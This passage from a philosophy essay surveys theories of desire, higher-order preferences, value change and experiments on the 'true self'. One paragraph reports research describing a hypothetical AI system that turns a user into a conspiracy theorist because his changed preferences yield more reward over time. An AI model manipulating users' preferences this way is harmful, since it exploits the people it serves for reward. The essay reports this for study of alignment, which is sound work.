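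Velleman faces his own version of the objection. A person who can't step back from a motive may simply be stuck with it, as a prisoner is stuck with his cell. Velleman can answer that a prisoner can wish he were outside his cell, whereas a person who questions her desire to act for reasons is using that desire to question it. This explains why she can't experience the desire as foreign to her, but it doesn't show that every action the desire supports is fully hers. For example, an unwilling addict may understand himself well, and taking the drug may make perfect sense to him as what an addict does at the end of a bad day.

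*Agency and Alienation* rejects the search Velleman began for an agent among a person's mental states. It argues that we should give up the standard explanation of action and recognize the person's place in the world she lives in. Velleman could reply that describing what someone's stomach does is a way of explaining how *she* digests her lunch, and doesn't leave her out. But people worry about whether their desires are truly their own, as they don't about their digestion, and an account of how the mind produces action may not settle that worry.

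### Whether the drive for sense is too thin

If Velleman is right, nearly everyone who acts has the motive he describes. A nurse and a swindler both want to do what makes sense to them, so the motive can't distinguish the nurse's standpoint from the swindler's. "Making sense of myself" is also a disappointing answer to the question of what either of them fundamentally values.

Velleman replies that this expects one thing to fill too many roles, since the word "self" doesn't name a single part of a person's mind. What governs her actions needn't be what she esteems or despises when she thinks about herself. She sees herself as distinct from other people because of her self-image, which includes her beliefs about her character and commitments. The drive for self-understanding can be the same in everyone because it works with a different self-image in each person.

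The reply relies heavily on the self-image, which may be false or come from someone else. A man whose family always called him hot-tempered may find it intelligible to shout at his colleagues. His drive to make sense of himself would then favour shouting, which would confirm his self-image. A review of Velleman's book *How We Get Along* describes a partial remedy. People understand themselves more easily when others understand them too, so the drive gives them a reason to take part honestly in a shared way of life. The man might therefore have a reason to calm down if his shouting bewildered his colleagues, but not in an office where everyone expects the boss to shout.

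### Revising a deep commitment

Bratman's theory allows people to revise their commitments, and a revision most easily counts as their own when a more general plan survives it. The law student can switch from criminal law to tort law while continuing with her degree. If she has learned something that gives her conclusive reason to switch, Bratman thinks refusing would be stubborn. Sartre's young man, by contrast, might decide to stay with his mother, reconsider without finding that either option outweighs the other, and leave to fight. He would govern himself at each moment, since each choice would rest on something he values, but Bratman thinks he would govern himself less well over time than if he had stayed.

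*On self-governance over time* (2021) accepts Bratman's use of self-governance to support norms of coherence at a single time, but doubts that it can support norms of stability over time. The doubt matters most for deep commitments. A priest who loses his faith may have no plan more general than his vocation, except perhaps to live honestly. If he decisively rejects the vocation, Bratman can say that the priest governs himself when he leaves, but not over the whole period before and after the change.

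Franklin's example of Kevin raises a further difficulty about such breaks. Kevin is torn over how to spend his summer. In a moment of awakening, he judges that it would be best to devote it to his family, and he decides to do so. Franklin thinks Kevin determines this decision himself, even though it doesn't come from a policy with which he was satisfied. Deciding may make the new motive Kevin's own from then on, but Bratman's theory requires a self-governed decision to come from an attitude that already represents the person's standpoint. The theory therefore better explains how people keep a commitment than how they make a new one their own.

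Velleman thinks a person can revise any part of her self-image, but she has to be able to make sense of the change. If her conduct and experience stop fitting her self-image, she may say that she no longer knows who she is. Velleman calls this a crisis in her *sense* of identity and denies that she is in danger of becoming a different person. For example, a priest who leaves the church may feel lost, but he is still the same person who entered it.

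Since self-images are partly self-fulfilling, a person can begin to change by thinking of herself differently, provided that the new self-image isn't plainly false. The accountant might truthfully think of herself as someone who is trying to find out what there is to care about in an audit. It would then make sense for her to read the next file slowly, even though she is still bored. She can't make herself love audits by deciding that she already does, because her boredom would remind her that she doesn't.

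## Preferences about preferences in value theory and economics

Watson gave up his first theory because people can judge a thing good without caring about it. The philosopher David Lewis avoids this problem by defining valuing as a kind of desire. In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009), first published in 1989, he holds that to value something is to desire to desire it.

Lewis's example is a thoughtful addict who desires his euphoric daze and hates himself for desiring it. He has no desire for an ordinary, sober state of mind, but he desires to desire one. Lewis concludes that the addict values sobriety, not the daze. Some people are strong-willed or lucky enough to desire just what they desire to desire, and for them valuing and desiring coincide.

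On this definition, the bored accountant may already value auditing. She wishes she wanted to open the file, and that wish counts as valuing even though she lacks the first-order desire to open it.

The definition covers too much. Frankfurt's doctor wants to want narcotics so that he can understand his patients, but he doesn't value taking them. The natural fix is to count only second-order desires that a person has for their own sake. This excludes the doctor, and also the accountant if she wants to want her work only because dull days feel long.

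Lewis considered identifying a person's values with her highest-order desires, whatever their order. He rejected the idea because nobody could then desire to value differently than she does. Such a desire would be her highest, so it would already count as her value. For example, a woman might love dancing even though her parents taught her that it was sinful. She wishes she didn't want to dance, and she also wishes she could lose that disapproval. If her third-order desire were her value, her values would not need to change. Lewis's definition, which identifies values with second-order desires, describes her better because she disvalues dancing and wants to stop disvaluing it.

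Lewis also uses valuing to explain what it is for something to *be* a value. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which for Lewis means with the fullest imaginative acquaintance human beings can have. The accountant would have to imagine, as vividly and thoroughly as she could, what it would be like to be absorbed in a ledger, and perhaps also what it would be like never to be. Someone who has hardly considered what life without law, loyalty or love would be like may desire to desire such a life, but Lewis thinks that desire is little evidence of whether such a life is a value.

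The condition is hard to meet, and for some changes imagination may not be enough. A woman who has never cared about any work may be unable to imagine caring about it. Philosophers discuss this difficulty under the name of transformative experience.

### Ranking one's own preferences

Economists and decision theorists usually talk about preferences, which compare one thing with another. In *Preferences among Preferences* (1974), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey used a smoker to show how a preference can itself be something a person ranks. Let S stand for smoking and N for not smoking. The smoker prefers to smoke:

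S pref N

But he would rather be someone who preferred not to:

(N pref S) pref (S pref N)

These two lines don't contradict each other, because one compares smoking with not smoking and the other compares two states of the smoker's mind. In Jeffrey's decision theory, people rank propositions, things that can be true or false. "I prefer smoking" is also a proposition, so the smoker can rank it along with the others.

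The second line gives the smoker a reason to do things that would change his preference, such as joining a stop-smoking programme. It doesn't by itself give him a reason to refuse a cigarette tonight, since refusing one may leave the preference as it was.

*Preference over preferences*, a paper in economics, defines preferring a preference as preferring to *behave* as if one held it. A smoker could satisfy such a preference by refusing every cigarette while still longing for one. Jeffrey's smoker, by contrast, wants the longing to go. The accountant is in the same position as Jeffrey's smoker, because she could read every file as slowly as a curious person would and still not have what she wished for.

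In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) objected that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. Sen thought that someone for whom these never differed would be rather a fool, even if her choices were perfectly consistent.

Sen proposed that a person's preference orderings can themselves be ranked, and he called such a ranking a meta-ranking. Suppose a man has one ordering of his options by his own welfare, another by his moral beliefs, and a third that he acts on. A meta-ranking can place the moral ordering first and the one he acts on second, above pure self-interest. He then gets credit for being better than selfish, although he falls short of his ideal. Sen thought meta-rankings could also be non-moral and express which preferences a person would prefer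 to have, as when someone wishes he liked vegetarian food more.

### How many levels are needed

Under Sen's proposal, the number of possible rankings grows very quickly from one level to the next. Suppose a woman can have meat, fish or vegetables for dinner. Leaving out ties, she can rank the three options in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. She can rank those six rankings in 6! = 720 ways, and those 720 in 720! ways, which is about 2.6 × 10¹⁷⁴⁶.

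This growth is less of a problem than it looks, because she needs at most one of the possible rankings at each level. Similarly, a shuffled pack of 52 cards is in only one of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. She also doesn't have to consider the six orderings one by one. If her rule is "the higher I rank vegetables, the better", it sorts them into three tied pairs.

A simpler way to use Sen's idea is to rank the individual comparisons inside an ordering, as Haret and Wallner (2021) suggest in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*. Suppose the woman ranks meat above fish and fish above vegetables, and then comes to accept that she should rank vegetables above meat. If she just adds this comparison, her preferences form a circle, so she must give up at least one of her original comparisons. If she cares more about keeping meat above fish, her new order is vegetables, meat, fish. If she cares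 more about keeping fish above vegetables, it is fish, vegetables, meat. If she cares equally about both, she drops both, and fish has no settled place. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible complete orderings, but each ordering has only nine comparisons between neighbours to rank.

Haret and Wallner stipulate that the new preference takes priority over existing ones. Their method shows how a person can revise her ranking coherently once she has accepted the new preference, but it doesn't determine whether she should have accepted it.

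That question leads back to the regress of endorsement, a more serious worry than the size of the numbers. The economist David George, who took up second-order preferences in *Meta‐Preferences* (George, 1984), works with two levels, and his use of them suggests why an economist can stop there. In *Preference Pollution* (2001), he argues that markets are good at giving people what they want but bad at giving them wants they would like to have. A snack company profits when it creates a craving and pays nothing to customers who would rather not have it, much as a factory may pay nothing for its smoke. To describe this failure, an economist needs to know what the customer prefers and whether she wants to have that preference. A third level would change the description only if it conflicted with the second.

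On this reply, higher levels of preference are possible but usually make no difference. That is enough for George's purpose of describing a conflict, but it doesn't explain why the customer's second-order preference should count for more than her craving, so it doesn't answer Watson's objection to Frankfurt.

Preferences above the second order can also matter in practice. In *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* (2011), the psychologist Stanovich imagines a smoker called John who would prefer to prefer not to smoke. On reflection, John may find that he would rather have this second-order preference than his preference for smoking. This third-order judgment supports the second-order preference and gives him more reason to see a doctor or stay out of smoky bars. But he may instead find that smoking matters more to him than his wish to be rid of it. Stanovich suspects that the wish would then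 gradually disappear.

Stanovich thinks three levels above the first is a realistic limit for most people, at least outside social matters. He also rejects the habit of treating the highest level as the true self. He prefers the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their boat at sea, standing on planks that may be rotten while they replace others. Similarly, the woman who disapproves of her own love of dancing used her parents' teaching to criticize it, and that teaching may itself have been flawed. She needs a third level to say what is wrong, but most of the conflicts that interest economists involve only two.

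### Why people have reason to keep the values they have

A person can compare different sets of values only by the standards she has, which are her present values. This gives her a general reason not to change them.

Suppose the accountant has ten free hours a week and could spend up to six of them on extra auditing. By her present final values, an hour at home is worth 2 points and an extra hour of auditing is worth 1. She therefore spends all ten hours at home, for 20 points. If she came to love auditing, she would spend six hours auditing and four at home. That week is worth (6 × 1) + (4 × 2) = 14 points by her *present* values, 6 fewer than a week with all ten hours at home.

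The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let V be her present values and W any others she might acquire. Let a be what she would do if she acted on V, and b what she would do if she acted on W. Since a is the best available option by V's standard,

V(a) ≥ V(b)

and the two are equal only when b is also a best option by that standard. By her present values, then, she can never gain from acquiring different ones, and she will usually lose. In this sense her values protect themselves. It makes no difference that she would be pleased afterwards, because her later pleasure in auditing counts now only as far as V gives it weight.

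The argument assumes that her values affect the results only through her own choices, and this is often false. Sen used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if neither does. Suppose two business partners get 3 points each if both work carefully and 1 each if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, he gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Two selfish partners will both cut corners and get 1 each. If both came to prefer working carefully with a careful partner, and each could tell that the other had changed, they would get 3 each by their original, selfish standard. A person can also do better at something by no longer aiming at it. A man who cares only about his own happiness might be happier if he came to care about his garden for its own sake.

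A second-order desire can reverse the result in another way. Suppose the accountant also wants, for its own sake, to be someone who loves her work, and this is worth 10 points to her. Changing then scores 14 + 10 = 24, compared with 20 for staying as she is. The desire must be worth more than 6 points to make up for the lost evenings.

She is still judging by her present values, which include her wish to love her work. By the standard of that wish, she could have reason to give up her attachment to her evenings, but she would have no reason to give up the wish itself. So the self-protection argument supports Watson's point that people judge some of their values by others that they keep, but it doesn't show that they must keep their first-order values.

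People may also gradually reach a position that they would have refused to adopt all at once. Suppose the accountant sees a benefit of 2 points in each step towards caring more about auditing, but also a downside equal to the square of the number of steps she takes at once. One step is worth 2 − 1 = 1 point, so she takes it. Three steps at once would be worth 6 − 9 = −3, so she would refuse them. But if each step changes her values so that she measures the next from her new position, the same calculation favours a second step and then a third. Each step is an improvement by the values she holds when she takes it, although the whole change is worse by the values she started with.

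### Binding a later self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit large estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he no longer exists and that the man asking is a corrupted later self.

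In middle age he does ask. His wife might reasonably feel, Parfit thinks, that she is still bound by her promise, because the man she made it to is no longer there to release her.

The nobleman makes sure that a change in his values won't affect what happens to the land, rather than trying to prevent the change. Under the self-protection argument, this is what someone who can't rely on staying the same should do.

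How far his wife should hold him to the document he signed as a young man depends on why he changed. If he has discovered that the peasants would immediately lose the land to moneylenders, he might want to revoke the document for their sake, and the young man should have wanted an exception for that. If he has merely grown used to comfort, that is exactly the change the young man foresaw. The hard case is if he has thought about property for twenty years and sincerely no longer believes in equality. Parfit elsewhere allows that a person can rationally ignore desires he lost because he changed his mind. But the young man would say that corruption feels like a sincere change of mind to the person it happens to, and his wife has no neutral way to tell which has occurred.

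Her choice would have been easier if he had valued being open to argument as well as being a socialist. He could then have asked her to refuse unless he gave reasons that his younger self would have taken seriously.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), argues that a person should not decide by her present values alone. He treats her past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and has her decide by a weighted average of their values. Past selves can have a claim to some weight, for instance when they made sacrifices for a project. On this view, the younger self of the middle-aged nobleman would have some influence over his decision, but not the power to block it that he had wanted.

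Suppose the accountant now rates the new life at 14 points but would rate it at 30 after changing. If she doesn't change, she will keep her present values and still rate her old life at 20. With equal weight on her present and future selves, changing scores (14 + 30) ÷ 2 = 22 and staying the same scores 20, so she should change even without a second-order desire to. If p is the weight on her present self, changing scores 14p + 30(1 − p), which is greater than 20 when p is less than 0.625.

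Pettigrew doesn't think rationality fixes one correct set of weights. This seems right, but it means two people with the same present and future values can reach opposite decisions and both be rational. The method also depends on comparing points between selves. If the changed accountant simply rates things more enthusiastically, her 30 may not represent more than her present self's 20.

Another problem is that averaging favors values that are easy to satisfy. If she could come to rate an evening of staring at the wall at 60 points, the average would favor that change even if her present values opposed it. Most people would not want to be changed in this way, and the worry resembles the one about adaptive preferences, in which people come to want only what they can get. Pettigrew can give less weight to a future self who has little in common with the present one, but the less weight he gives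 it, the closer he comes to letting present values alone decide.

Recent work on AI systems that influence their users uses these tools. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary system that can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. Doing so loses 100 points by his original values but gains 100 at every later step by his new ones, so a system that adds up his ratings over a long enough period will always do it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that designers should regulate how such systems change people's preferences, and its criteria include whether people endorse the changes on reflection.

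### Fixed tastes and chosen preferences

The argument so far has assumed that people's basic preferences change. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker thought economists should avoid assuming this. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains: "both are there, will be there next year, too". They advised economists to explain a change in behaviour by looking for a change in prices or incomes before supposing a change in taste.

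Stigler and Becker say that a man who hears more and more opera over the years has the same taste for musical pleasure he always had, even though he seems to have acquired a taste for opera. In their account, practice has made him better at producing that pleasure. Suppose an hour of opera gives a novice 1 unit of pleasure and an experienced listener 3. Each unit now takes him twenty minutes instead of sixty, so he chooses more of it. By contrast, past heroin use reduces the euphoria that each dose produces, so a user who insists on the same amount of euphoria has to take more.

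If they are right, the accountant could come to enjoy auditing without any change in what she fundamentally values. She has always liked solving puzzles, and auditing would become a better means to that because, as her skill grows, an hour of auditing gives her more of it.

This probably happens in many cases where people say their values have changed. One test is what would happen if she lost the skill. On Stigler and Becker's account, her interest should fade when auditing no longer gives her the pleasure of solving things. If she retired with failing eyesight and still cared whether the firm's books were honest, it would be more natural to say that she had come to value something new. Stigler and Becker could reply that she always had a taste for honest books and only now gets satisfaction from it. But if they can add a hidden taste whenever they need one, no behaviour could count against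 their theory.

Albert Hirschman, an economist who drew on Frankfurt's work, replied in 1984 that Stigler and Becker had overlooked the changes that matter most. He agreed that a switch from apples to pears is of little interest. But people also argue about their values, form preferences about their own preferences, and sometimes change how they live as a result. A man who loves meat may decide that he ought not to love it and, after some struggle, become a vegetarian, even if the price of meat hasn't changed. Stigler and Becker can explain his new diet, perhaps as a response to new information about farming, but their theory does not account for his wish to have different tastes.

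In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), Douglas Bernheim and three co-authors model people as able to choose the worldview from which they judge their experiences. A person considering a new worldview looks at her future partly through her current one and partly through the one she expects to have. The weight she gives to the expected one is a trait they call "mindset flexibility". In the accountant's case, a person with no flexibility rates the change at 14 and stays as she is, as the self-protection argument predicts. A person with flexibility f rates it at 14 + 16f and changes if f is greater than 0.375.

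This is the calculation made with Pettigrew's weights, in reverse, since 0.375 is 1 − 0.625. But Pettigrew asks how much a person should let her future values count, while Bernheim and his co-authors want to predict what she will do, so they treat the weight as a fact about her that could differ from person to person.

Their model explains behavior that Stigler and Becker have trouble explaining, such as making the best of a dull job by coming to see it as important. But it still takes something as fixed. The accountant can choose her worldview, but not her flexibility, which determines how attractive each choice looks to her. The model also doesn't require her to wish, in Frankfurt's sense, that she had different desires. She might adopt the new outlook simply because life would seem better with it, much as the man at the opera goes again because he expects to enjoy it.

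## The view that values are found

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously, Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2004) allowed people less choice over what they value than Bernheim and his co-authors do. He argued that people can work out what to value only by starting from what they already care about. In his view, they never chose the deepest of these concerns but discover them, sometimes late and sometimes to their surprise.

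### Caring and loving

Frankfurt had come to think that philosophers rely too heavily on the notion of desire. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Reasons of Love* quotes him calling it "heavily overburdened, and a bit limp". In the lectures, Frankfurt imagines a man with an idle urge to flick away a crumb. The man is willing to act on the urge, so he has the will he wants, but flicking the crumb doesn't matter to him, and he wouldn't mind if the urge vanished before his finger moved.

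Someone who *cares* about a thing wants it and also wants to go on wanting it, at least until he gets it. He regards neglecting the desire as a lapse, and would try to revive it if it faded. Suppose a man is learning Welsh and notices that he hasn't opened the book for three weeks. If this troubles him and he signs up for a class, he cares about learning Welsh, even though on any given evening he wants crisps more than he wants to study. The accountant doesn't yet care about auditing in this sense, because she has little desire for it that she could commit herself to, but she may well care about being someone who is absorbed in her work.

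Frankfurt treats love as a kind of caring, an involuntary concern for the existence and the good of what one loves, for its own sake. It attaches to one particular thing, so no substitute will do, however similar. People can love a tradition or an ideal as well as a person. Frankfurt excludes infatuation and obsession, and he thinks strong feelings usually accompany love but aren't essential to it. The essential feature is that the lover can't help counting the good of what he loves as a reason to act.

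Nimtz (2000) objects that a concept of love without emotion leaves out what could explain love's role in people's mental lives. A father who reliably acts for his son's good, but feels no pleasure when his son succeeds and no dread when he is late home, is an odd example of love. The objection challenges Frankfurt's use of the word "love" more than his view of values, which requires only that some involuntary concerns give people their final ends.

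### What a person cannot bring herself to do

According to tradition, Martin Luther refused to recant before the Diet of Worms in 1521 with the words "Here I stand; I can do no other." Refusing put his life in danger, so he had a good reason to recant. Frankfurt (1982), in *The importance of what we care about*, took Luther's words to mean that he had the power to recant but couldn't muster the will to do it, and had no wish to be able to. Frankfurt called this kind of limit a volitional necessity.

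In another of his essays, a mother much like the one in the objection to Watson decides to give up her child for adoption, but when the moment comes, she finds that she can't. She has run into a limit on her will that she didn't know about when she was deliberating. She still believes adoption would be best and has found no flaw in her reasoning.

Frankfurt thinks love imposes two such limits. The lover can't help loving, and therefore can't help treating the interests of what he loves as reasons to act. Many of these necessities are particular to one person, but Frankfurt thinks others come from human nature, such as caring about staying alive and about avoiding crippling injury, complete isolation and endless boredom.

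Bernard Williams argued that a person's projects give her a reason to go on living. Frankfurt thinks this is true only of seriously depressed people. Everyone else, he thinks, intends to go on living anyway, and wants worthwhile projects partly to avoid boredom. He concludes that people's interest in staying alive gives them reasons but doesn't itself rest on a reason.

### Why "what should I care about?" depends on a fact

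Suppose the accountant asks whether she *should* care about auditing. She might try to set all her existing concerns aside and look for something that makes auditing important. Frankfurt argues that she would never get started:

1. A thing is important only if it makes a difference.
2. Some differences are trivial, so the difference it makes must itself be important.
3. To know whether a thing is important, she must therefore already know how to tell whether the difference it makes is important.

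Audits affect whether a company's accounts are accurate. Accurate accounts help pensioners keep their savings, and their savings determine whether they can heat their homes. Someone deciding whether to care about audits can ask at each step whether that difference is important, and pointing to a further difference only raises the same question. Frankfurt thinks this regress of importance ends only when she reaches a difference she cares about. If she cares whether old people are cold, she has a reason to care about audits, but no fact about audits could give her a reason if she cared about nothing at all.

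So what the accountant should care about depends on what she *does* care about, which is a question of fact that she can get wrong. Frankfurt points out that vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about their health. He also leaves room for counting what a person would care about if she were properly acquainted with it. Auditing could therefore already be important to the accountant, without her having noticed, because it is connected to something else she cares about.

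The argument shows that reasoning about importance needs a starting point, but it is less successful in showing that the starting point must be someone's caring. A realist, who thinks some things matter whatever anyone's attitude to them, can reject the second step for something like agony, which can matter without making any further difference. Frankfurt's own stopping point is similar, since a difference the accountant cares about is important to her even if it leads to nothing else.

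Frankfurt also moves from what is important to what is important *to a person*. Plausibly, nothing is important to the accountant unless it connects with her concerns. A realist can agree and add that it matters that the pensioners are cold, even if she doesn't care.

### Hume's scratched finger

Hume wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Frankfurt agrees that someone with this preference needn't have made a logical error. But we would call him crazy, and Frankfurt thinks we would mean it literally. The man's will is defective, because he is prepared to make a choice that the rest of us could not bring ourselves to make.

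Frankfurt calls preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch volitional irrationality. Something would already be wrong with a person who had to weigh the two before deciding against it. He compares the limits of the will to the limits of logic. Unlike a contradiction, destroying the world to avoid a scratch is conceivable, but he calls it *unthinkable*.

Realists have a simple explanation of why it is unthinkable to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch: the world really is more important, and sane people can see this. Frankfurt complains that realists usually don't make clear how anyone sees it. He thinks nothing is important in itself. In his view, people notice that they can't choose certain values and mistakenly attribute this to the things they value rather than to their own wills. He considers values objective only in the sense that a person can't control them voluntarily.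 They are like her blood pressure, which is a fact about her that she can be mistaken about and can't change by deciding to.

On this view, Hume's madman has made no mistake. Frankfurt calls the madman's will "deformed", but adds that this is how it looks from our point of view, and that we couldn't reason with him about his ends. When people's deepest loves conflict, their only options may be "to separate or to slug it out". Frankfurt thinks this is a discouraging fact of life, not a defect in his theory.

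This is a bigger problem for Frankfurt than he acknowledges. If most people came to share the madman's preference, he would have no standard outside human wills by which they had become worse. And when people recoil from the madman's choice, they are usually thinking of the billions of people who would die, and hardly at all about what they could bring themselves to do. Frankfurt's explanation of why they can't make the choice therefore differs from the one they would give. He has to say that theirs is an illusion, and his case for this depends mainly on how hard it is to make sense of realism.

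### Changing what one cannot help caring about

If Frankfurt is right, the accountant can't come to love auditing just by deciding to. But she can make it more likely, for example by asking for the pension funds' files or sharing an office with a colleague who enjoys the work. Frankfurt accepts that people can encourage or discourage love in such ways, though sometimes nothing they do has any effect. She would still have to wait and see what she came to care about.

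She can also correct her view of what she already loves. Frankfurt gives the example of someone who cares about both worldly success and peace of mind, then discovers that pursuing one interferes with the other. Learning what each involves may show him which he loves more. People may also misunderstand the person or cause they love, or misjudge themselves because their own motives are hard to make out. Frankfurt thinks that once someone has learned all she can about herself and the things she cares about, she has nothing further to get right.

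Introspection may not be enough to learn what one values. The mother thought carefully about adoption but didn't learn that she couldn't go through with it until she tried. Most people never face such a test, so they may never learn what some of their deepest values are. They may also be wrong about the values they profess, like a man who believes he could never betray a friend until someone offers him enough money.

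A person who loves something wholeheartedly can't even try to stop. Imagine a father who could take a harmless pill that would end his love for his daughter and let him sleep at night. He is able to swallow it, but Frankfurt would say he can't bring himself to, because he has no desire at all to be free of the love. This goes further than the argument that values protect themselves, according to which people have a reason to keep the values they have. The father couldn't act on a reason to change even if he had one.

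The father's love could still end. Frankfurt says that the universal necessities never change but that personal ones can, and that "love comes and it goes" even within one life. Years of estrangement might end the father's love, though he could not end it himself. Deliberate change is possible mainly for people who are already divided. The accountant has a better chance of changing than he does, because she is not wholeheartedly attached to her boredom.

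Frankfurt also held that people need such limits, because someone who could care about anything would have nothing to guide her decisions and would choose arbitrarily. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* argues instead that people can form cares of their own without first discovering something they can't help caring about. The reply has some force in ordinary cases. A man choosing between learning Welsh and the cello may have good reasons for each without finding it unthinkable to give up either.

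### Unwelcome love, phobias and worth

People sometimes love what they wish they didn't. A woman may have lent her brother money four times, know that he will never repay it, and be unable to stop caring what happens to him. She would be relieved to stop. Her love is involuntary, but it lacks the authority Frankfurt gives to love, because she doesn't welcome it.

Frankfurt's reply is partly a stipulation. He concedes that often we can say only that part of a person loves something and part of her does not. To keep the discussion simple, he then assumes that lovers have no inner conflict. The necessities of love don't coerce such people, who can't help endorsing them wholeheartedly. This position is consistent, but it means that love settles what to care about only for undivided people, who by Frankfurt's own account are not the usual case. He says in a note that someone with an irreducible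 inner conflict must either separate one part of himself radically from the other or endure the turmoil, and the woman with the brother already faces that choice.

An inability may also come from a phobia. A man with agoraphobia who can't make himself walk to the shops may say "I can do no other" as truthfully as Luther did, but he hasn't discovered that he values staying indoors. Watson asked what kinds of volitional necessity there are and, according to Metapsychology's *Agency and Answerability*, ended up distinguishing three motivational structures.

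Frankfurt answers that compulsions, addictions and similar forces make people submit unwillingly. Their power comes from outside the will, whereas the power of love is the lover's own. We can test for this difference by asking whether the person would accept a cure. The agoraphobic man would probably take one gladly, but Luther would have been appalled by a medicine that enabled him to recant.

The test gives an awkward result for Killmister's Sally, who is loyal to her fear of flying. She might refuse a cure, so her inability to board a plane would pass the test. Frankfurt could answer that her fear isn't love because it isn't a concern for the good of anything. That seems right, but it means wholeheartedness isn't enough to tell a value from a phobia. We also have to ask what the inability is about.

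The same question complicates Frankfurt's own example. Suppose the mother had concluded that adoption would be better *for the child*. If love is a concern for the child's good, her love should have helped her go through with it. A need to keep the child near her, or a fear of being alone, may have stopped her. She has learned that she can't give up the child, but she may not yet know why.

Realists object that love responds to worth. *Frankfurt and Romantic Love* contrasts Frankfurt with a rationalist who, when asked why he loves a woman, describes her. On Frankfurt's view, the lover can say little more than that she is who she is. Frankfurt accepts that seeing value in something can *cause* a person to love it, but denies that love requires this. He thinks parents see their children as exceptionally valuable because they love them, rather than the other way around, and that some parents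 love children in whom they see no particular merit. This fits well with his requirement that love admit no substitute, since a father who loved his daughter only for her wit would have reason to prefer a wittier girl.

Frankfurt's view is more convincing than the realist's about parents' love, but it fits other loves less well. If the accountant came to love auditing, she would probably explain why by mentioning the savings it protects. If she then learned that her firm's audits were a sham that protected nobody, she would expect her love to fade, and she might think it *ought* to. Frankfurt can describe this as a love that depended on a false belief. But she would be treating the worth of the work as her reason for loving it, as the realist says.

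### Experiments on the true self

People who acquire a new value often say they have discovered what they valued all along. Experiments on the "true self" are relevant to this claim. Knobe concluded from cases such as Sandra's aversion to heroin that people see whatever they themselves think is good as part of someone's true self. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) had found the same pattern in earlier studies.

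Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of these studies with 803 Americans. The original studies had 130 and 201 participants. In the first study, each participant read twelve short descriptions of people who had changed, four for the better, four for the worse, and four in a morally neutral way, such as a change involving cats and dogs. Different participants read opposite versions, so some read about a person who overcame alcoholism and others about a person who developed it. They then said whether the change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" formed by society and other people, or from neither.

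On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the four bad changes and 1.46 of the neutral ones. The kind of change accounted for roughly 20 percent of the relevant variation in answers, compared with 39 percent in the original study. The effect differed between stories. About 65 percent of participants attributed overcoming alcoholism to the true self, and only 35 percent attributed becoming an alcoholic to it. But in a story about a boss the pattern reversed, and in one about a romantic partner there was no reliable difference. Participants attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self, so they were willing to think that some people are bad deep down.

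The second study bears more directly on the feeling of discovery. Participants rated, on a nine-point scale, whether something deep within the person had *always* been calling them to the new way of life. Four of the changes were towards values that the researchers classed as liberal, such as a sexist becoming an egalitarian, and four were towards values they classed as conservative, such as an atheist becoming religious. Lee and Feldman report these average ratings:

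| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Both groups were more inclined to believe that someone who converted to their own values had been that way all along. This effect was much larger than in the original study.

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked which changes would make someone a different person. In one of their five experiments, 148 Americans read about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after an accident. They rated, from 1 to 7, how much they disagreed that the patient is still Jim. The average was 2.3 when his mind was unaffected, 3.7 when he lost his memories of his life, 3.7 when he lost his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his moral conscience.

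In another experiment, 209 people estimated how much a pill would change someone if it removed a single trait. Moral traits averaged 61 percent, personality traits 52 percent, and desires and preferences 40 percent. Wanting to be a doctor scored 36 percent. In a third experiment, 118 people imagined that someone had been reincarnated with their true self intact, and chose which of two traits was more likely to have survived. Every moral trait ranked above every non-moral one, even though people generally consider intelligence and creativity more desirable than compassion and wholesomeness. Feldman and Wong (2025) replicated this work in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*.

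These participants would probably see little change in who the accountant is if she came to love auditing for its puzzles, and more if she came to care about honesty. But *People can find their true selves outside moral pursuits* reports four preregistered studies, with 2,911 participants, which found that people don't always think a life of moral excellence brings someone closest to their true self.

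Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, in *The True Self*, review evidence that people think of both their own and other people's true selves as good, and that they tend to see improvements as discoveries of something already there. Belief in a good true self also appears in Russia, Singapore and Colombia. People also judge that rock bands and conferences keep more of their identity when they improve than when they get worse. Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one, because what people include in it depends on their own values and no observation seems able to refute claims about it.

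This makes the feeling of discovery weaker evidence that a value was there all along. If the accountant comes to love auditing and approves of the change, she is likely to feel that she always valued honest books, whether or not she did. Suppose she would have this feeling 80 percent of the time if she always had valued them, and 60 percent of the time if she had only recently begun to. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the feeling raises the probability that she always valued them from 50 percent to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 percent.

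It weakens Frankfurt's theory less, since the theory doesn't rely on this feeling. Frankfurt expects people to be wrong about what they love, and he doesn't think what lies deepest in them must be good. The mother's failed attempt to give up her child shows only what she cares about now. She could have begun to care in this way a month earlier, and the limit on her will would have felt the same.

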